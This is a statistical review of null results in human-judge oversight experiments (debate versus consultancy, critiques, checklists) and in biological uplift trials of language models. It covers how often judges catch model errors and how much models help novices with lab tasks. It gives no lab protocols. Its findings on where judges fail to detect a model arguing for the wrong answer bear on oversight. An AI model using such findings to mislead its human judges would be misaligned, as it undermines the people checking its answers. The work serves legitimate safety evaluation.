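> In a randomized study, 300 paid reviewers each checked one language-model answer to a technical question, 150 with a written critique and 150 with a debate between two copies of the model. Reviewers were right 70.0% of the time with critiques (105 of 150) and 72.0% with debates (108 of 150), a difference of 2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.3 to 12.3, *p* = 0.70). The preregistered plan named accuracy as the primary outcome and 5 points as the smallest gain that would justify the cost of debates. The interval includes gains well above 5 points as well as substantial losses, so the result is inconclusive. It does not show that debates help or that the two protocols are equally accurate. The study had 80% power only for gains of about 13.5 points or more, and 16% power for a gain of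 5. Accuracy was low enough to leave ample room for improvement, and 141 of the 150 reviewers assigned to debates opened them, according to the logs. A study with 80% power to detect a 5-point gain would need about 1,250 reviewers per protocol. The findings concern one model and one set of questions. The public data file contains every judgment, with anonymous labels for reviewers and questions.

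## Null results in experiments on helping people oversee models

Many experiments on oversight compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can usually ask questions. The debaters and advisers may be people or models. Most experiments have the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser scores 50%.

Experiments with human judges have produced some positive results and some null results that are stated firmly. Few of the papers give an interval for the difference between protocols. Unless noted otherwise, the intervals and minimum detectable effects below are reconstructed from published percentages and sample sizes. A null result counts as informative here if its interval excludes a gain of 5 percentage points, the threshold used by the company that pays reviewers.

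### Debates about a text the judge could read

The two debate experiments by Parrish and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Judges chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one without enough time to read the story properly.

In the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds per question. Workers saw the story alone, with short excerpts chosen to support each answer, or with both the excerpts and a written argument for each answer. They rotated through these conditions and never saw a question twice. Three workers judged each question in each condition, and the released data cover 1,472 questions, which makes about 4,400 judgments per condition.

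The paper breaks accuracy down by type of question. Weighting the types by their approximate shares gives about 67% with the story alone, 73% with excerpts, and 71% with excerpts and arguments. Adding arguments to the excerpts lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. If the judgments were independent, the interval for the change would run from −4.5 to −0.7 points. Shared workers and questions probably make it wider, but even a standard error twice as large gives an interval from about −6 to +1. This is an informative null because it excludes a gain of 5 points. The excerpts raised accuracy by about 6 points, so the experiment could detect help.

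The finding applies to offering arguments to people in a hurry. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or from some point on. The writers had also worked separately, so neither responded to the other's argument.

Parrish and colleagues added rebuttals in their two-turn experiment. They tested 32 freelancers, kept the better half, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Each judge answered questions both with and without arguments. When judges had only a weak incentive to abstain, they answered correctly 2.0 percentage points less often with the first arguments than without them, and 2.6 points less often after the rebuttals.

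The paper doesn't state the number of judgments, so the interval depends on an assumption. Suppose the effect of arguments varies between judges with a standard deviation of 5 points. If each of the 16 judges answered 25 questions per condition, the interval for the first arguments would run from about −9 to +5 points. With 100 questions per condition, it would run from about −6 to +2. The degrees of freedom in one analysis also fit 13 judges rather than 16, and fewer judges would widen both intervals. The experiment probably rules out a gain of 10 points but may not rule out one of 5. The evidence from the single-turn experiment is much stronger.

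### Help from a model without a debate

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a simpler form of help. Participants answered multiple-choice questions after chatting with a model that often made mistakes. Five people worked on MMLU, and another five worked on QuALITY with a five-minute limit. Everyone answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

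| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

These averages leave out one person from each group. Those two people scored 84% and 89% without help, far above the other participants and above the model. Bowman and colleagues wanted judges who knew less than the model, which gave them a reason to exclude these two, and they acknowledge the selection effect. The exclusions cannot account for the whole benefit. If both people were included and had gained nothing from the model, the average gain would fall from 18.2 to 14.6 points on MMLU and from 28.2 to 22.6 on QuALITY.

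With four judges per task, clustering is a more serious concern. Suppose different people's answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, and the benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 points. The interval for the gain over working alone then runs from about 8 to 29 points on MMLU and from 18 to 39 on QuALITY. Both intervals stay above zero even if the benefit varies twice as much between people.

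It is less certain that people with the model do better than the model alone. They scored about 10 points higher than the best prompting method on each task, with an interval from roughly 1 to 18 points. Two separate groups of people had nearly the same lead, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The gain's implications for oversight are less clear. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the conversations and found that participants were right less often on MMLU when they had exchanged more than one turn with the model. The researchers suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. But participants may have had longer conversations about harder questions, so the correlation is weak evidence that questioning the model was useless.

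However, a rough calculation supports their suggestion. MMLU questions have four options, so people who score 57.2% could know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If they kept the answers they knew and copied the model on all other questions, where it was right 57.2% of the time, they would score 75.6%, close to the observed 75.4%. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the model does as well on the questions they don't know as on the others. Under those assumptions, people could have achieved the whole gain without catching any of the model's errors. This method would stop working once the model correctly answered every question its judges knew the answer to.

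### Debate compared with consultancy

Later experiments on QuALITY hid the story from judges so that they could not rely on their own knowledge or reading. The debaters could read the story and quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) report that judges began 91% of debates with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer.

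In one study, 19 people, most with experience of competitive debating, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and 74% of 96 consultancies with a human adviser (*p* = 0.04). The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 21 percentage points, and the minimum detectable effect was about 15 points. Only a difference of about 10 points or more could have been significant in a study of this size, so the estimate of 10 may well be too high.

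The result remains just significant at the 0.05 level after accounting for clustering by judge. Michael and colleagues fitted a mixed model that allowed for differences between judges in skill and in how well they did under each protocol, and the p-value rose to 0.0487. This analysis matters because the judges varied a lot. The best two judged a combined 36 debates and were right in all of them.

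The team collected data from February to August 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed during those months. Judges therefore had more practice with debate, and differences between the spring and summer participants could explain some of the gap between debate and consultancy. No reanalysis can fully correct for this, but randomly assigning sessions to the protocols over the same period would have prevented it.

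With GPT-4 as debater and adviser, accuracy was 78% in 87 debates and 80% in 76 consultancies. The interval for this difference runs from about −15 to +10 points. The null result is inconclusive because that interval includes a gain from debate as large as the one with human debaters.

The effects of debate with skilled human debaters and with GPT-4 differ by about 12 points, but the interval for that difference runs from −4 to +29 (*p* ≈ 0.13), so the results don't show that debate works with skilled humans but not with GPT-4. Michael and colleagues say they find evidence that more skilled debaters make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Their four accuracy figures fit that pattern, but they are also consistent with skill having no effect on either.

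In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stronger AI debaters. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts, and a second model chose the most persuasive. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21 based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, not their accuracy. Each judge received 47 questions, and the test phase produced 953 judgments. Accuracy was 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% when judges saw only the question.

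Each protocol had a static version, in which the judge read a finished transcript, and an interactive version, in which the judge could comment after each round. Debate beat consultancy in both, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.048. If the judgments were spread evenly over these four conditions and the question-only control, each had about 190. A 10-point lead would then have an interval from about 2.5 to 17.5 points.

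If the two p-values come from tests that treat judgments as independent, clustering with a design effect of only 1.02 would push the interactive result above 0.05, while the static result would need a design effect of 2.8. Some clustering is likely, because about four judges in each condition answered each question. In the static version, they also read the same transcript, so one badly argued debate could mislead all of them. With four judgments per transcript and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect would be 1.9, and the static result would stay below 0.05.

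Khan and colleagues also conclude that letting judges interact with debaters does not improve accuracy, because the two versions of debate gave identical results. The interval for that comparison extends about 6.5 points either way, so this null result is inconclusive by the 5-point standard.

Debate has also helped people with strong prior opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. These judges decided whether claims from a set of 121 were true, before and after a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. Each protocol had 448 sessions. Final accuracy was 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy, a difference of 10.1 points with an interval from about 4 to 16.

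This result is the most robust of the debate comparisons. Judges completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates each, but with a correlation of 0.1 between sessions by the same judge, the interval widens only to about 2 to 18 points. Judges were also slightly more accurate at the start of debates (63.2%) than at the start of consultancies (61.4%), and subtracting this difference leaves debate with an advantage of 8.3 points.

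The evidence about who benefits is much weaker. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views (*p* < 0.01) and 4.7 points for skeptics (*p* = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues describe the benefit as largest in the mainstream group, but their test of the interaction, which accounts for repeated judgments by the same person, gives *p* = 0.13. The interval for skeptics alone runs from about −4 to +14 points, so debate may help them just as much.

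### What 192 participants could detect

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with a stricter comparison. In both, participants consulted a model that was free to give its own answer, and they knew it was usually but not always right. The questions covered medicine, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants knew these subjects, and their initial answers in the first experiment were right only 55% of the time.

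In that experiment, 192 people each answered four questions. The researchers had recorded the model's answers beforehand, and exactly three of the four were right. Participants did not see these answers. Everyone chatted with a model before giving a final answer, and half first read two arguments by a model, one for each answer. A power analysis had suggested that 192 people would give 85% power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

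That calculation was for comparing people's accuracy with the model's. The model's accuracy was fixed at 75%, so only the people's average was uncertain, and all 192 people contributed to it. People were right 71% of the time (published interval 68% to 74%), clearly worse than the model when it was asked directly.

Comparing the protocols is a different task, because each average comes from only 96 people. If each person counts as one observation, the smallest effect that the study could detect with 80% power is:

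*d* = 2.80 × √(2/96) ≈ 0.40

An effect of 0.4 standard deviations is twice the effect of 0.2 used in the power analysis. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would have taken about 390 people per group. The published intervals imply that people's scores had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, so an effect of 0.4 is 8 points and an effect of 0.2 is 4 points.

Counting the repeated answers separately doesn't solve the problem, because it uses no new information. The repeated questions had already helped in the first calculation, because averaging four answers makes each person's score less noisy. Four answers from each of 96 people make 384 answers per group, and putting 384 into the formula gives *d* ≈ 0.20. But this *d* is measured in standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer. That standard deviation is about 45 points, so a *d* of 0.20 is an effect of 9 points.

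The two figures, 8 and 9 points, differ slightly because the second treats a person's four answers as independent. Here they were probably a little less alike than independent answers would be, because everyone had exactly one question that the model got wrong, which pulled people's scores closer together. In most studies, differences in skill would spread people's scores further apart and so raise the first figure.

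People who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +10 points. It includes gains of twice the 5-point threshold, so the result is an inconclusive null. Recchia and colleagues accurately report that they found no overall advantage, but the data don't rule out that the arguments help. The paper also reports that accuracy was significantly below the model's in the group without arguments but not in the group with them. This difference in significance doesn't show that the arguments helped.

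One exploratory result hints at a real benefit. On the questions that the model had answered wrongly beforehand, people who had read both arguments were more often right (*p* < 0.001). Clustering by person cannot explain this, since each person had only one such question. With 96 answers per group, a p-value that small implies a gap of at least about 20 percentage points. The model was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 20-point gap on those would raise overall accuracy by 5 points, which the overall comparison had too little power to detect reliably. The finding needs replication because the analysis was exploratory, but it concerns the cases that matter most for oversight.

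The second experiment was much more precise. In it, 106 freelancers each answered the same 48 questions. For each one, they read the model's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. Mean accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. The interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +1 points, so the null result is informative. Basic pay was $840 per person, or about $89,000 in total.

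The result is this precise partly because most people apparently accepted the model's answer almost every time. Someone who always did so would have scored exactly 75%. Scores in the group without the list had a standard deviation of only 4 points, less than the 6 points that chance alone would produce on 48 unrelated questions. The result is therefore weak evidence about lists good enough to make people challenge the model. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful.

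The interval also applies only to these 48 questions. If the list's effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for similar questions runs from about −5 to +2 points, which still excludes a 5-point gain.

Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73%. Recchia and colleagues call this comparable to the other groups, but the interval around that average runs from about 64% to 82%, so research without AI answers could be clearly better or clearly worse than research that starts from the model's answer.

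### Why the results differ

The next table gives the main comparisons. Positive differences favor the protocol named first. The intervals for the debate-versus-consultancy experiments treat judgments as independent, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

| Comparison | Judges | Judgments per condition | Difference in points | 95% interval | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
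| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn: arguments or excerpts only | 194 | about 4,400 | −2.6 | −6 to +1 | 5 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn: arguments or excerpts only | 16 | not stated | −2.0 | −9 to +5, or −6 to +2 | 6 to 10 |
| Bowman and colleagues: MMLU with or without a model | 4 | 400 | +18 | +8 to +29 | 15 |
| Michael and colleagues: human debate or consultancy | up to 19 | 154 and 96 | +10 | 0 to +21 | 15 |
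| Michael and colleagues: AI debate or consultancy | up to 19 | 87 and 76 | −2 | −15 to +10 | 18 |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debate or consultancy | 21 | about 190 | +10 | +2.5 to +17.5 | 11 |
| Rahman and colleagues: AI debate or consultancy | up to 68 | 448 | +10 | +4 to +16 | 9 |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment: both arguments or none | 192 | 384 | +4 | −2 to +10 | 8 |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment: list of points to check or none | 106 | about 2,500 | −1 | −3 to +1 | 3 |

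Low power explains some of the disagreement. The null result with GPT-4 as debater and the one from Recchia and colleagues' first experiment are both compatible with gains of 10 points, so they don't conflict with the positive results. But the single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues excludes a gain of even 2 points, while Khan and colleagues' interval lies entirely above 2 points. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, so something about the experiments must differ.

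Weak debaters are one possible explanation for the null results. The GPT-4 debaters in the 2023 experiment quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Khan and colleagues likewise found that weak arguments for the correct answer were the most common cause of error in debates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judge accuracy rose with debater strength. But weak debaters don't explain the earlier null results well, because people wrote the arguments for both of those experiments, and the arguments in the two-turn experiment averaged more than 7 out of 10 for quality.

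A better explanation for those nulls is that the questions were fairly easy for judges who could read the text. With the story and excerpts in front of them, judges in both experiments answered correctly about three-quarters of the time. The arguments took some of their attention from the story and added little that they could not find themselves. When the story was hidden, judges started near 50%, and the debate was their only source of information about it. Debate may therefore be useful mainly when the judge cannot examine the evidence directly. It is meant for that situation, but none of these experiments varied access to the text while keeping everything else the same.

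Judges' own knowledge probably explains much of the 2022 gain on MMLU, and Recchia and colleagues may have been unable to reproduce that gain because their judges lacked that knowledge. Judges' knowledge can't explain the results with hidden stories, where they knew nothing relevant at the start.

The choice of baseline also matters. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with having no arguments, whereas the later experiments compared it with consultancy, in which a single adviser was wrong half the time. If the adviser misleads people, debate can outperform consultancy without helping anyone, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason for debate's success. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate raised accuracy by 6.9 points over judges' first answers, while consultancy lowered it by only 1.4. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment with human judges showed the same pattern.

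An adviser who argues for the answer it believes is a harder baseline to beat than one assigned a side at random. Trusting the randomly assigned adviser gives 50% accuracy, but trusting the model in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment gives 75%. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with a modern frontier model that chose its own side. Detecting an improvement from 75% to 80% would take about 1,091 independent judgments per protocol, more than twice as many as in any of the debate-versus-consultancy experiments in the table.

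## Null results in trials of whether models help with biological work

Developers and governments use uplift trials to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Most of these trials compare people who can use a model and the internet with people who can use only the internet.

### Two null results from early 2024

RAND, an American research organization, published one of the first trials, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Teams of three planned an attack, and experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale. The main comparison had 12 teams, three for each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had a different chatbot. Teams with the first chatbot scored 0.12 points higher than teams without one (*p* = 0.87), and teams with the second scored 0.56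 points lower (*p* = 0.25).

Those p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly −1.3 to +1.6 points and −1.5 to +0.4 points. The intervals would be wider if they allowed for having only four teams per condition. The null is therefore inconclusive, at least for the first chatbot. Walsh (2024), reviewing the study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, writes that no team produced a plan likely to succeed. This may be a floor effect, in which a task is so hard that useful help barely changes the scores. An extra team with long experience of language models scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. When teams differ that much, four per condition are too few to show what the chatbots added.

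OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and half of each group could use GPT-4. Access raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 among the experts and by 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift".

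With 25 people per condition, a one-sided test at the 0.05 threshold has at least 80% power only for gains of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. OpenAI also applied a Bonferroni correction. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would lower the threshold to 0.001 and cut the power to detect a gain of 0.7 standard deviations to about 27%. OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only comparison.

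Critics objected to the correction, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that readers should find the results more worrying than comforting. The correction is reasonable if all 50 comparisons matter equally. But OpenAI could have avoided the correction by naming total accuracy as the main outcome in advance, and it says in its paper that false negatives may do more harm than false positives in this kind of test.

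"At most" is a claim about the upper end of the interval, so statistical significance would not have settled the matter either. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, the standard error was up to 0.53 and the interval could reach 1.9 points. OpenAI writes that nobody yet knows how large an increase would be dangerous, so there was no limit to compare this figure with. The two gains also do not show that experts benefit more than students, because the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard one.

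OpenAI kept the study small partly for safety, since every participant learns something about making biological threats. That concern will limit the size of uplift trials even when there is enough money for larger ones, but it doesn't apply to studies in which people rate summaries or judge debates.

### Trials with about ten people

Some earlier uplift studies were far smaller, with as few as 8 to 10 participants, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes trials from Anthropic's system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Novices with Claude 4 did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports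 a trial with 33 participants in which access to the model significantly raised the scores of biologists with PhDs, from 0.37 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A null result from a trial with five people in each group provides almost no evidence about a model's safety, because such a trial has 80% power only if the groups truly differ by about two standard deviations. If the outcome is success or failure, a two-sided exact test is significant only when one group has at least four more successes than the other.

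*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that was too small to establish much. Novices had two attempts at a harmless laboratory task. Four of the five people with ChatGPT completed it, compared with three of the five without. The interval for this 20-point difference runs from about −31 to +60 points. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one without. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed any gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues correctly say that the pilot lacked the power for significant results. They call the results consistent with uplift, but the results are also consistent with ChatGPT making novices less successful.

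### How the Active Site trial lost its power

The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial of 153 novices that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. The trial's main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a harmless virus. Hong and colleagues used pilot simulations to predict how many participants would succeed.

| Outcome | Internet only: assumed | Internet only: observed | With models: assumed | With models: observed |
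|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The assumed rates for all three tasks differ by 21.6 percentage points. A one-sided test at the 0.05 threshold has 90% power to detect that difference with about 75 people per group, so the plan was sound if its assumptions held. A two-sided test would have needed about 90 per group.

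The prediction for cell culture was close, but the other two predictions for the group without models were more than three times too high. An outcome that requires success at several tasks is especially sensitive to such mistakes, because each task that proves harder than expected lowers the chance of succeeding at all of them.

There were four successes in the group with models and five in the group without, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.759. The p-value is above 0.5 because the test was only for a benefit and the group with models did slightly worse. Given five successes without models, the group with models would have needed at least 13 for a significant result.

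For rare outcomes, precision depends much more on the number of successes than on the number of participants. The logarithm of the ratio between two success rates has a standard error of roughly √(1/*a* + 1/*b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of successes. With four successes with models and five without, the standard error is √(1/4 + 1/5), or 0.67, so chance could make the estimated ratio almost four times too high or too low. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more successes with models would have changed the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

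Hong and colleagues later recalculated the trial's power using the success rate observed without models. They report 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. The exact test they used for the main result is more conservative and had roughly 23% and 57% power to detect these effects. The planners had assumed that models would almost triple the odds, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of the size it was designed to detect.

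The general formula shows how many people a new trial would need. Without models, 5 people succeeded and 71 did not, so the odds were 5/71, or 0.070. Doubling them gives 0.141, which corresponds to a success rate of 12.3%. The two rates differ by 5.8 points, and their variances add up to 0.170:

*n* = 7.85 × 0.170 / 0.0577² ≈ 401 people per group

The exact test raises this to about 435 people per group, or 870 in all, which is between five and six times as many as Active Site recruited. The next table shows the same calculation for other success rates, without the adjustment for the exact test.

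| Success rate without models | Rate if the odds double | People per group to detect doubled odds | People per group to detect tripled odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 134 | 55 |
| 18.8% (assumed) | 31.7% | 176 | 63 |
| 6.6% (observed) | 12.3% | 401 | 137 |
| 1% | 2.0% | about 2,400 | about 800 |

A team can avoid this problem by choosing an easier outcome, but that outcome may be less informative about the danger, because hardly any novice can complete the tasks that matter most for biological weapons.

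### What the secondary analyses add

Because the main comparison was imprecise, Hong and colleagues pooled results from all five tasks in the trial (the three core tasks, a warm-up exercise and a measurement task). They decided to do this after seeing that few people had finished. Their Bayesian model gives each participant a skill level that affects their results on every task. It allows the benefit of access to vary between tasks, but pulls each task's estimate toward the average, most strongly for tasks with few successes.

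The statistical model estimates that people with access to a language model were 1.32 times as likely to complete all three core tasks as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate rose from 0.79 because people with access did better on four of the five tasks. Whether that evidence should affect the core estimate depends on how similar the tasks are, and five tasks are too few to measure that similarity well. For a typical new task of this kind, the estimated ratio is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that access helps.

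Cell culture, where about half of the participants succeeded, showed the clearest sign of a benefit. The success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher with models (interval −1.8 to +28.1, one-sided *P* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gain was 17.2 points (*P* = 0.025). But cell culture was one of four secondary outcomes, and a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125. Leaving out people with poor attendance also weakens the randomization, because access to a model may affect who keeps coming.

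Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. For 21 of the 22 steps, more people reached the step with a model than without one. Anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons are closer to four independent ones, one for each task. Chance could therefore produce this result much more easily than it could with 22 independent steps, where it would be almost impossible. For those four tasks, the estimated probability that access to a model helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%.

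These exploratory results are based on more successes than the main comparison, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect. They are weaker evidence than a planned test of equal precision because researchers can choose among many outcomes, groups of participants and statistical models. If they base some of those choices on the data, the usual error rates no longer hold. A small benefit is likely, but researchers should run a new trial with progress through the steps as the planned main outcome before treating the size of the benefit as established.

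In an exploratory analysis, Hong and colleagues report that people who used the models more did not perform better, and take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But for each increase of one standard deviation in use, the odds of success at cell culture were 1.39 times as high, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use may have helped a great deal.

### What forecasters expected

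Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, and virologists predicted 30% and 40%.

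The data contradict the forecasts for the group with models more clearly than the forecasts for the group without. For the group with models, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 2% to 13%, which excludes all three median forecasts above. For the group without models, it is about 3% to 14%, so a forecast of 12% may have been right.

Sixty-five of the forecasters answered a second survey after learning the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered theirs, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial's results may not account for the whole change.

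### Wrong advice or a lack of skill?

Some readers took the null result as evidence that laboratory work depends on practical skill that a chatbot cannot teach. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and from RAND, tested that explanation by reviewing the participants' notebooks and conversations. They focused on a planning step in the cloning task that people could do entirely on a computer.

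In the original data, 56 of the 60 people with models who reached the step of choosing materials appeared to have passed it, but only 12 completed the task, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle. However, the original coding counted people as correct if the right materials were anywhere on their list. The notebooks showed that only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, and four of those chose an unsuitable method. Only the remaining 29 could have succeeded, which raises the success rate at the practical stage from 12 in 56 (21%) to as high as 12 in 29 (41%).

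Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the models' wrong advice was partly to blame. Models from 2026 avoid several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If all 60 people had planned correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with models would have completed the task instead of 12. This projection is optimistic because people who caught the models' mistakes may also have been better in the laboratory.

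These counts cover only the group with models, so they cannot show whether wrong advice left people worse off than searching the internet would have. But they do weaken the assumption that the result will hold for later models.

### A positive result on a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit in the same period, with some of the same models. Their participants answered difficult biology questions or solved programming problems, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. In the abstract, they describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5.

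The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice work. It could still detect the effect because the effect was large and each of those ten answered many questions under both conditions. Detecting a rise from 5% to 17% takes only about 100 independent answers per condition. The ten alternated between conditions in a fixed order rather than a random one, which could have introduced some bias, but probably not enough to explain a gain this large.

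On one of the eight sets of tasks, people with models scored slightly lower than people without them (0.534 versus 0.582). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the benefit disappeared because everyone had received the key scientific paper in advance. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models sometimes refused to answer, so this null result provides little evidence about uplift.

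A direct comparison supports a real difference between the computer and laboratory results, which could not be inferred just from one being significant and the other not. In the Active Site trial, the odds ratio for the core laboratory tasks was 0.78, with an approximate interval from 0.20 to 3.0. The odds ratio for the computer tasks was about 5.3 times as large, with an interval for that ratio from roughly 1.3 to 22 (*p* ≈ 0.02). The models evidently helped more with questions than with laboratory work, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. The two studies recruited different people, which could explain part of the gap.

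### Does the null result lower the risk?

Parry and colleagues' survey supports treating the trial as useful but not decisive evidence. A simple calculation suggests that a modest change of mind was reasonable. Nine people succeeded, four with models and five without. Given nine successes in total, that split is about two and a half times as probable if models have no effect as if they double the odds of success. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of a doubling at about 29%.

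The trial also rules out some effects that people feared. Forecasters said a fivefold gain, from 5% to 25%, would raise their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. The upper end of the interval for the ratio is 2.62, so the trial excludes a fivefold gain for these models and participants. The interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, which excludes both the 21.6-point gain that the planners assumed and the 15-point gap between the median forecasts.

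But the same data don't exclude the *relative* gain that people expected. The planners' assumed rates differ by a factor of 2.1 and the median forecasts by a factor of 2.25, and both are inside the interval. Whether the absolute or relative gain matters more depends on the danger in question. For novices in a fully equipped laboratory, the trial shows that models added at most about 7 successes per 100 people. Real attackers without such a laboratory would succeed far less often, so a limit of 7 percentage points is of little use for judging how much models would help them. A ratio might apply to them better, and the trial doesn't rule out that models more than doubled the success rate.

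### Who has to prove what?

If developers could release a model whenever a trial like Active Site's found no statistically significant uplift, a model that doubled the odds of success would pass about three times out of four. Developers would also have an incentive to run small trials, because a dangerous model is more likely to pass a smaller trial.

Zhang and colleagues argue that developers and governments must show that models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier, or else add much stronger safeguards. Showing this statistically calls for a one-sided equivalence test with a limit fixed in advance. If the success rate without models is 6.6% and models have no effect, a trial would need about 365 people per group to rule out a doubling of that rate with 80% power, and about 1,070 per group to rule out a 50% increase. Active Site's trial had groups of 77 and 76, so it was unlikely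 to meet either standard even if models had no effect.

Meeting this burden is costly, and it also requires a limit that nobody has agreed on. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to novices would be meaningful, two years after OpenAI raised the same problem. Without a limit, critics can call any null result inconclusive and developers can call it reassuring. With one, a null result from a large enough trial could support safety by showing that a particular model adds less than the agreed amount for particular people and tasks.

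### Describing behavior instead of testing hypotheses

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal significance tests do not make sense in uplift studies, because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much and outcomes are too hard to measure. They say researchers should instead record in detail how people use the model, where they go wrong and what helps them recover. In their own early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

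The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is the best argument for this approach. They learned from the notebooks and conversations that wrong advice, as well as a lack of practical skill, had stopped many participants. No statistical test on nine successes could have revealed this. Researchers can also check newer models for the specific errors found in these records without running another eight-week trial.

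The case against testing is weaker. Variation between people widens the interval without making it invalid. A description without a comparison group cannot show whether people would have made the same mistakes using the internet alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues also say that regulators and designers do not currently face "go/no-go" decisions that depend on uplift studies, but Anthropic had already made such a decision when it placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, partly because of uplift trials.

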